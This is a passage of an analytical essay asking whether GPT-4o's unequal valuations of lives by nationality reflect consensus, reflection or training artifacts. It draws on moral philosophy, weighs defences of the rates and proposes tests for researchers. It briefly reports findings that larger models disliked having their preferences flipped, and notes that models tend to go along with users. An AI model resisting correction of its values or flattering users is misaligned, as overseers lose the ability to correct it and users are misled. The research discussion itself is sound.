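The stated preferences of a small model are therefore fairly easy to change. But the test was easier than it looks, because the new pairs were made up of outcomes the model had already seen. Each outcome appeared in about 55 training pairs on average, so the model could learn where it ranked and apply this to new pairs. Mazeika and colleagues report better evidence of generalisation from their map of political views, where the retrained model moved away from the cluster of other models. They illustrate the method with an example in which an American life is worth five Norwegian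 lives before retraining and one afterwards, but they don't report exchange rates between nationalities for the retrained model.

How easily a preference changes also depends on the training method. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, a second round of supervised fine-tuning could return the model to equal agreement with both parties from any starting point, if the final training set was roughly balanced. With DPO, a balanced set left the original preference almost intact, and a strong preference shifted only when a clear majority of the examples opposed it. Some training sequences that included GRPO couldn't restore equal agreement with any mixture of examples.

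Changing a preference through retraining reveals little about where it came from. Fine-tuning can cover up a preference that the base model learned from text, or remove one that earlier fine-tuning introduced. To trace the source, researchers would have to remove or alter the suspected data, retrain the model from the stage before that data was used, and see whether the preference still appeared.

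The simulated assembly is also a poor substitute for a human one, mainly because its citizens each cast a single vote without hearing evidence or talking to each other, although a diagram of the method describes this step as reaching consensus. Members of a real assembly deliberate and sometimes change their minds, which is the main reason to hold an assembly instead of a poll.

Six votes is a very small sample. If 60% of the simulated public preferred an outcome, six random members would mostly vote the other way about 18% of the time and tie about 28% of the time. Pooling thousands of pairs averages out much of this noise, but it can't correct an error that all the simulated citizens share.

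The instructions for the simulated citizens also shaped the result. They told Democrats not to assume far-left ideologies and Republicans not to assume moderate ones, which probably moved the target to the right. None of the citizens were independents, and a citizen's party was unrelated to the rest of the profile. All the citizens were American, so even a perfect simulation would leave out most of the people whose lives the exchange rates compare.

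The simulator and the retrained model are also both versions of Llama. The experiment raised agreement to 90.6% by training a small Llama to give the answers of a larger one that was simulating Americans. In effect, it copied values from one model to another, which is one way values unlike any human population's could have spread.

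## Deciding whether the view is consensus, reflection or neither

If no population values one Japanese life at ten American lives, the rate can't express a consensus. The fact that nobody holds it doesn't show that it is wrong, or that training on so much human thought has led the system to a moral truth that people have missed.

### New views, good and bad

In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery to their fellow Quakers. They asked readers to imagine being sold into slavery themselves, as European sailors feared they would be if a Turkish ship captured them. The local meeting passed the protest to higher ones, which declined to act. Philadelphia's Quakers didn't forbid their members to own slaves until 1776. Anyone who rejected the protest during those 88 years because hardly anybody agreed with it would have been wrong.

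But being few isn't what made the settlers right. Most views that nobody shares are mistaken. Most random orderings of the eleven nationalities would probably match no population, and they wouldn't reflect any insight.

Unlike the shuffling computer, the settlers had an argument. They started from a rule their readers already accepted, to treat others as they would want to be treated, and showed that it covered people their readers had left out. A sceptic could check each step. A view that no population holds can therefore still be based on beliefs that many people share, and the question is whether GPT-4o's ranking is based on such beliefs.

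### What reflection requires

John Rawls described one method of reflection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains it in detail. The method begins with considered judgments, which people make without hesitation when they are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. People then look for principles that would explain these judgments. Where the principles and judgments conflict, people can revise either, and they continue until the two agree.

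Reflective equilibrium can be narrow or wide. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares the narrow version to a grammar, which describes how someone already speaks. The wide version also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant knowledge from fields such as psychology and economics, and it may overturn the judgments it started from. GPT-4o's fitted utilities are at best like a grammar, since they summarise its choices without testing them against any argument.

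Some philosophers add an independence constraint to prevent circular arguments. Suppose someone defends saving the Japanese person with a theory that Japanese lives contain more of value, but believes the theory only because saving that person feels right. The theory then adds no support beyond the feeling itself.

Roderick Firth proposed instead, in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine everyone's experience, and is dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. The observer is also disinterested, which Firth defined as having no preferences that require a proper name to state. A disinterested observer could therefore want to help poor people first, but not to help the Japanese because they are Japanese.

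In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B, so in an obvious sense he wants box B.

In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. Fred's real motive is hatred, which he believes is never a good reason to kill. He would reject the plan if he hated Steve less, so his stated reason is only a rationalisation.

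Yudkowsky also considers how hard it would be to explain such an improved wish to the person as they are now. They might agree at once, agree only after years of education, or find it incomprehensible. He would trust an incomprehensible wish much more as a warning against doing something than as an instruction to do it. By that rule, if nobody could follow a model's reasons, those reasons might justify caution but not allocating medicine by nationality.

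His essay is about the wishes of humankind, so applying it to a single model means using only its tests. The essay uses "coherence" to mean agreement between people's improved wishes. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so this agreement isn't the same as a majority vote.

Together, these accounts suggest five conditions that researchers can check.

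| Condition | Main source | What would count against a view |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Rawls | No principle explains the choices, or the choices are the principle's only support |
| Facts | All three | The view changes when someone corrects a factual mistake |
| Redescription | Firth | The view changes when the same people get a different name |
| Stability | Rawls and Yudkowsky | Further thought overturns the view |
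| Endorsement | Yudkowsky | The holder disowns the view on seeing it |

Most people's opinions would fail at least one of these conditions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls wide reflective equilibrium "an impossibly demanding method" in its pure form. It makes sense to ask how far a view meets the conditions, and to hold models to the same standard as people.

### Coherent values can still be terrible

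Mazeika and colleagues write that coherent preferences "reflect a meaningful notion of value", but preferences can be perfectly coherent and still reflect values that almost everyone would find monstrous.

In *Morality as Consistency in Living* (1999), Allan Gibbard gives the example of an ideally coherent version of Caligula, the Roman emperor notorious for his cruelty. This Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. He makes no factual mistakes, never contradicts himself, and is content with his aims after thinking them over, so he would pass a test of coherence.

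He would also pass all five conditions. He can state his principle and apply it to anyone under any name, and he endorses it gladly. Passing the conditions therefore doesn't show that a view is correct. The conditions can rule out views with no principle behind them, but judging the rest requires moral argument.

Sharon Street, in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), accepts that an ideally coherent Caligula would have reason to torture people. In her view, what someone has reason to do depends on what follows from their own values, and there is no further standard for those values to meet. She argues that this conclusion seems intolerable partly because we picture a human tyrant, who would have mixed feelings and false beliefs. She thinks a being who loved suffering with perfect consistency would be more like an alien, and that our own values would still give us every reason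 to stop him.

*Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* raises a worry about views of this kind. If the moral truth is whatever we would think at the end of reflection, then reflection could lead us to any conclusion, such as "maximize bricks!", and that conclusion would be right simply because we reached it.

No experiment on a language model will settle this dispute, but the verdict on GPT-4o doesn't depend on it, because even on Street's view, values have to survive the holder's own scrutiny. Her title refers to Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, and so might schedule an agonising operation for one. On one interpretation, his preferences change at midnight and he bitterly regrets the appointment. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports Street's point that his earlier and later selves would then be in conflict.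 A model that favours Japanese people in a one-letter answer but rejects that preference after a paragraph of thought has a similar conflict, so it resembles this man more than Caligula.

Street's position also wouldn't give anyone else a reason to adopt a model's values. A hospital that used the model to prioritise patients would have to judge the model's exchange rates by the hospital's own values.

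### Applying the conditions to the nationality rates

The original answers contain no reasons, because the format allowed only one letter. In the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard*, which covers models from 2026 such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, each model gives a brief reason before choosing between two people, companies or countries. The questions about countries ask which one the model trusts and whose growing influence it would welcome, so the rankings don't show how it values lives. But researchers could use the same format for the nationality list and collect reasons like those the dashboard publishes for each pair.

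Researchers would then need to check whether the stated reasons predict other choices. Suppose a model says it prefers to save Nigerians over Americans because Nigerians are poorer. If poverty is the real reason, it should also prefer to save a poor American over a rich Nigerian. If it chose the rich Nigerian instead and gave a new reason, its explanations would look like Fred's explanation for killing Steve.

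GPT-4o can state each country's average income and life expectancy, but the question gave no ages, and the version that apparently produced the chart didn't say what would happen to the people in the other option. When the informal rerun spelled out that they would die, the rate fell from about 6.2 American lives per Japanese life to about 1.7. In changing its answer this much on learning what was at stake, the model was a little like Fred on learning which box holds the diamond. Researchers could also specify in the question that every patient is 40 years old and would live to 75. If the rate stayed the same, neither the patients' ages nor their remaining years could explain it.

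Nobody has published a test of whether the models' preferences among nationalities survive redescription, though newer models badly failed such a test when the same immigrants were referred to by two different terms. In a stricter version based on Firth's definition, researchers could remove the countries' names and describe each group by its income, life expectancy and access to hospitals. If the model then treated the groups equally, its original preference would depend on the names themselves or on associations that the description leaves out.

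The available evidence counts against the rates being stable. Mazeika said that reasoning brings them much closer to one, which suggests that further thought overturns them, although he gave no figures. Rawls's rule about hesitation may also apply. If the ten-to-one rate comes from a slight preference and a weak response to numbers, the model barely has a judgment for reflection to start from.

The reasoning of other models also changes with the task. Trhlik and colleagues found that clichés were most common in the neutral context and in news articles, and about half as common in vlogs and Reddit posts. School essays and Reddit posts had the most explicit arguments. A thoughtful person would also write differently in each genre, so these differences don't show that the models weighed different considerations. Researchers would have to compare the reasons in the texts, not just the style,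 to find that out.

GPT-4o also does badly on endorsement, since it may deny the preference when asked outright. Another result from Mazeika and colleagues concerns whether models want to keep their values in general, which is different from approving of a particular value after seeing it. They had models compare ordinary outcomes with futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had flipped. Larger models tended to dislike a flip more when it reversed a stronger preference. The researchers add that these answers don't show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

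A better test would show the model its own choices between nationalities and ask which it would keep. Models often go along with what a user seems to believe, so the researchers should also show another copy of the model a fake ranking that reverses the one its choices imply. People can fail this kind of test. When Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) secretly handed participants a photograph of the face they had just rejected, most didn't notice, and many explained why they had chosen it. If a model endorsed both the real ranking and the fake one, its endorsement would not be evidence that it holds the real one on reflection.

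### Three defences of unequal rates

A view can be right even if its holder can't defend it, so it is fair to look for reasons that might support GPT-4o's. The table compares the reported order of nationalities with the orders that would follow from three possible principles. The order by income uses 2024 national income per head at market exchange rates.

| Basis | Order, from most to least priority |
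|---|---|
| GPT-4o's choices | Nigerians, Pakistanis, Indians, Brazilians, Chinese, Japanese, Italians, French, Germans, Britons, Americans |
| Priority to the poorest | The same, except that Britons come before Germans |
| Longest life expectancy | Japanese, Italians, French, Germans and Britons (nearly tied), Americans, Chinese, Brazilians, Indians, Pakistanis, Nigerians |
| Redress for colonial rule | Nigerians, Pakistanis, Indians, Brazilians and Chinese ahead of the rest, with Britons probably last |

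Giving priority to the worse off is the best of these defences. Many philosophers believe that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, and the order by income is almost exactly GPT-4o's. But the sizes of the gaps don't fit. Suppose the weight of a life falls as income rises, according to the formula

weight = income^(−k)

where a larger k means a stronger priority for the poor. Income per head was roughly $1,100 in Nigeria, $32,500 in Japan and $86,000 in the United States. Americans are therefore about 2.6 times as rich as the Japanese, and an exchange rate of ten to one requires a k of about 2.4. With the same k, one Nigerian life would equal about 3,000 Japanese lives. GPT-4o's rate was only about two. A k of 0.2 would match that rate, but would then make one Japanese life worth only about 1.2 American lives.

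No single value of k comes close to both rates. Adjusting incomes for the cost of living narrows the gap between Japan and the United States, which makes the ten-to-one rate even harder to justify. National income is also a crude guide to who is worse off, because some Nigerians are rich and some Americans are poor, so someone who cared about poverty would want to know each patient's own circumstances.

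The second defence is that some rescues give people more years of life. Ranking the six rich countries by life expectancy gives the same order as GPT-4o, with the Japanese first and the Americans last. But the five poorer countries then fall below them, in the reverse of GPT-4o's order. The ratios between life expectancies are also far too small to justify GPT-4o's ratios. Life expectancy at birth is about 85 years in Japan and 55 in Nigeria, so even the largest ratio is less than 1.6 to one.

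A defender could argue that Nigerians rank highly partly because they probably have more years left to live, since the typical Nigerian is about 18 and the typical Japanese person about 49. But the typical American, at about 38, also has more years left than the typical Japanese person, so the same reasoning would put the Japanese below Americans.

The experiment by Trhlik and colleagues can test this defence directly, because its outcomes for each region include both a death prevented and a year of life added. If a model favours a region only because preventing a death there adds more years, its preference should disappear when every option adds exactly one year. Anyone could check this with the utilities the researchers have released, though they did not test GPT-4o.

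The third defence, redress for colonial rule and occupation, explains at most part of GPT-4o's ranking. Britain ruled Nigeria, India and what is now Pakistan, Portugal ruled Brazil, and foreign powers including Japan occupied parts of China. Someone who wanted to compensate for this might favour all five nationalities over the other six, as GPT-4o did. But the largest gap should then be between the Chinese and the Japanese. GPT-4o's rates for those two are within a factor of two of each other, and the tenfold gap is between two rich countries, one of which was a colonial power. Redress also doesn't explain why Americans rank below Britons, whose empire was much larger.

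Neglect could also mean that doctors and donors give too little attention to patients in poor countries. This is a good reason to send money there, since the same sum may save more people. But the question already fixes how many people each option saves, so a model that also favored these patients because they are neglected would count that advantage twice.

Combining the defences, with poverty ranking the first five nationalities and longevity the other six, would reproduce the whole order apart from the near tie between Germans and Britons. But the only reason to change principles halfway down the list is to match GPT-4o's answers, and the independence constraint is meant to exclude this kind of support. Longevity also can't justify a rate of ten to one between the Japanese and Americans, because they differ by only a few years.

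### Whether equality is only a trained norm

If reasoning does bring the exchange rates close to one, the model may have revised its first answer after reflection. Or it may only be repeating what it was trained to say about equality, in which case the equal rates are no more reflective than the unequal ones.

This objection is serious, but it doesn't follow just from the model having learned the principle in training. The Germantown settlers also learned from other people the rule about treating others well. They showed they understood it by applying it to a case their teachers had overlooked, and researchers can look for the same ability in a model.

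One test for reflection is to ask about groups that no one has taught the model to treat equally, such as people who live on the left and right banks of a river. A model that understands why nationality is irrelevant should see that the riverbank is irrelevant too. It should also notice when a difference between the groups matters. If a treatment cures 90% of patients on the left bank and 10% on the right, a model can prefer to treat the left bank because that saves more people, without valuing those people more highly. A model that expressed no preference because all lives are equal would be repeating a slogan.

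Researchers could also give the model pairs of arguments for unequal treatment, one reasonable and one with a planted error. A model that reflects should find the error and give the better argument more weight, even if it rejects both. A model that dismisses both in the same words is probably repeating a norm, and one that accepts both is probably just agreeing with the user.

The most informative experiment would vary the norm in training. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of a base model on the same material, except that one copy's examples treat all lives as equal and the other's put compatriots first. Both copies would then reason at length about new cases. If each copy returned to the norm it was trained on, the reasoning would have added very little. If both reached the same conclusion and gave reasons that predicted their other choices, the conclusion would be harder to dismiss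 as a trained response.

The closest existing result supports the sceptic. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on political opinions, reasoning only brought the models back towards the balance of views in their training examples. The experiments used survey questions on which large groups of people disagree, so reasoning might have more effect where one side has much better arguments.

Even as a trained norm, equality has some advantages over the ten-to-one rate. The model can state it as a principle that applies to people under any name, and endorses it when asked. None of this has been true of the unequal rates. But a model can have a defensible view without having reached it by reflection, and people who rely on its judgment in new situations need to know whether it reached the view that way.

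### A decision procedure

Researchers can classify a surprising preference in four steps.

1. Ask the question in several ways that keep the people and the stakes the same. If the preference disappears, it is a test artifact. If it only shrinks, continue with what remains.
2. Look for evidence that the developer wanted the preference. If there is some, the preference is a designed stance. The developer's reasons for it should then face the same questions as anyone else's.
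3. If there is no such evidence, test the preference against the five conditions. Where it depends on a factual mistake, correct the mistake and test it again. A preference that persists across rewordings but has no reasons behind it, or that the model abandons after further thought, is a training artifact. This verdict is provisional, because developers seldom publish their training data.
4. If the preference meets all five conditions, it is a candidate for a reasoned view. People should then examine the argument for it as they would examine one from a stranger. An ideally coherent Caligula would also get this far, so nobody should act on the view until the argument has persuaded them.
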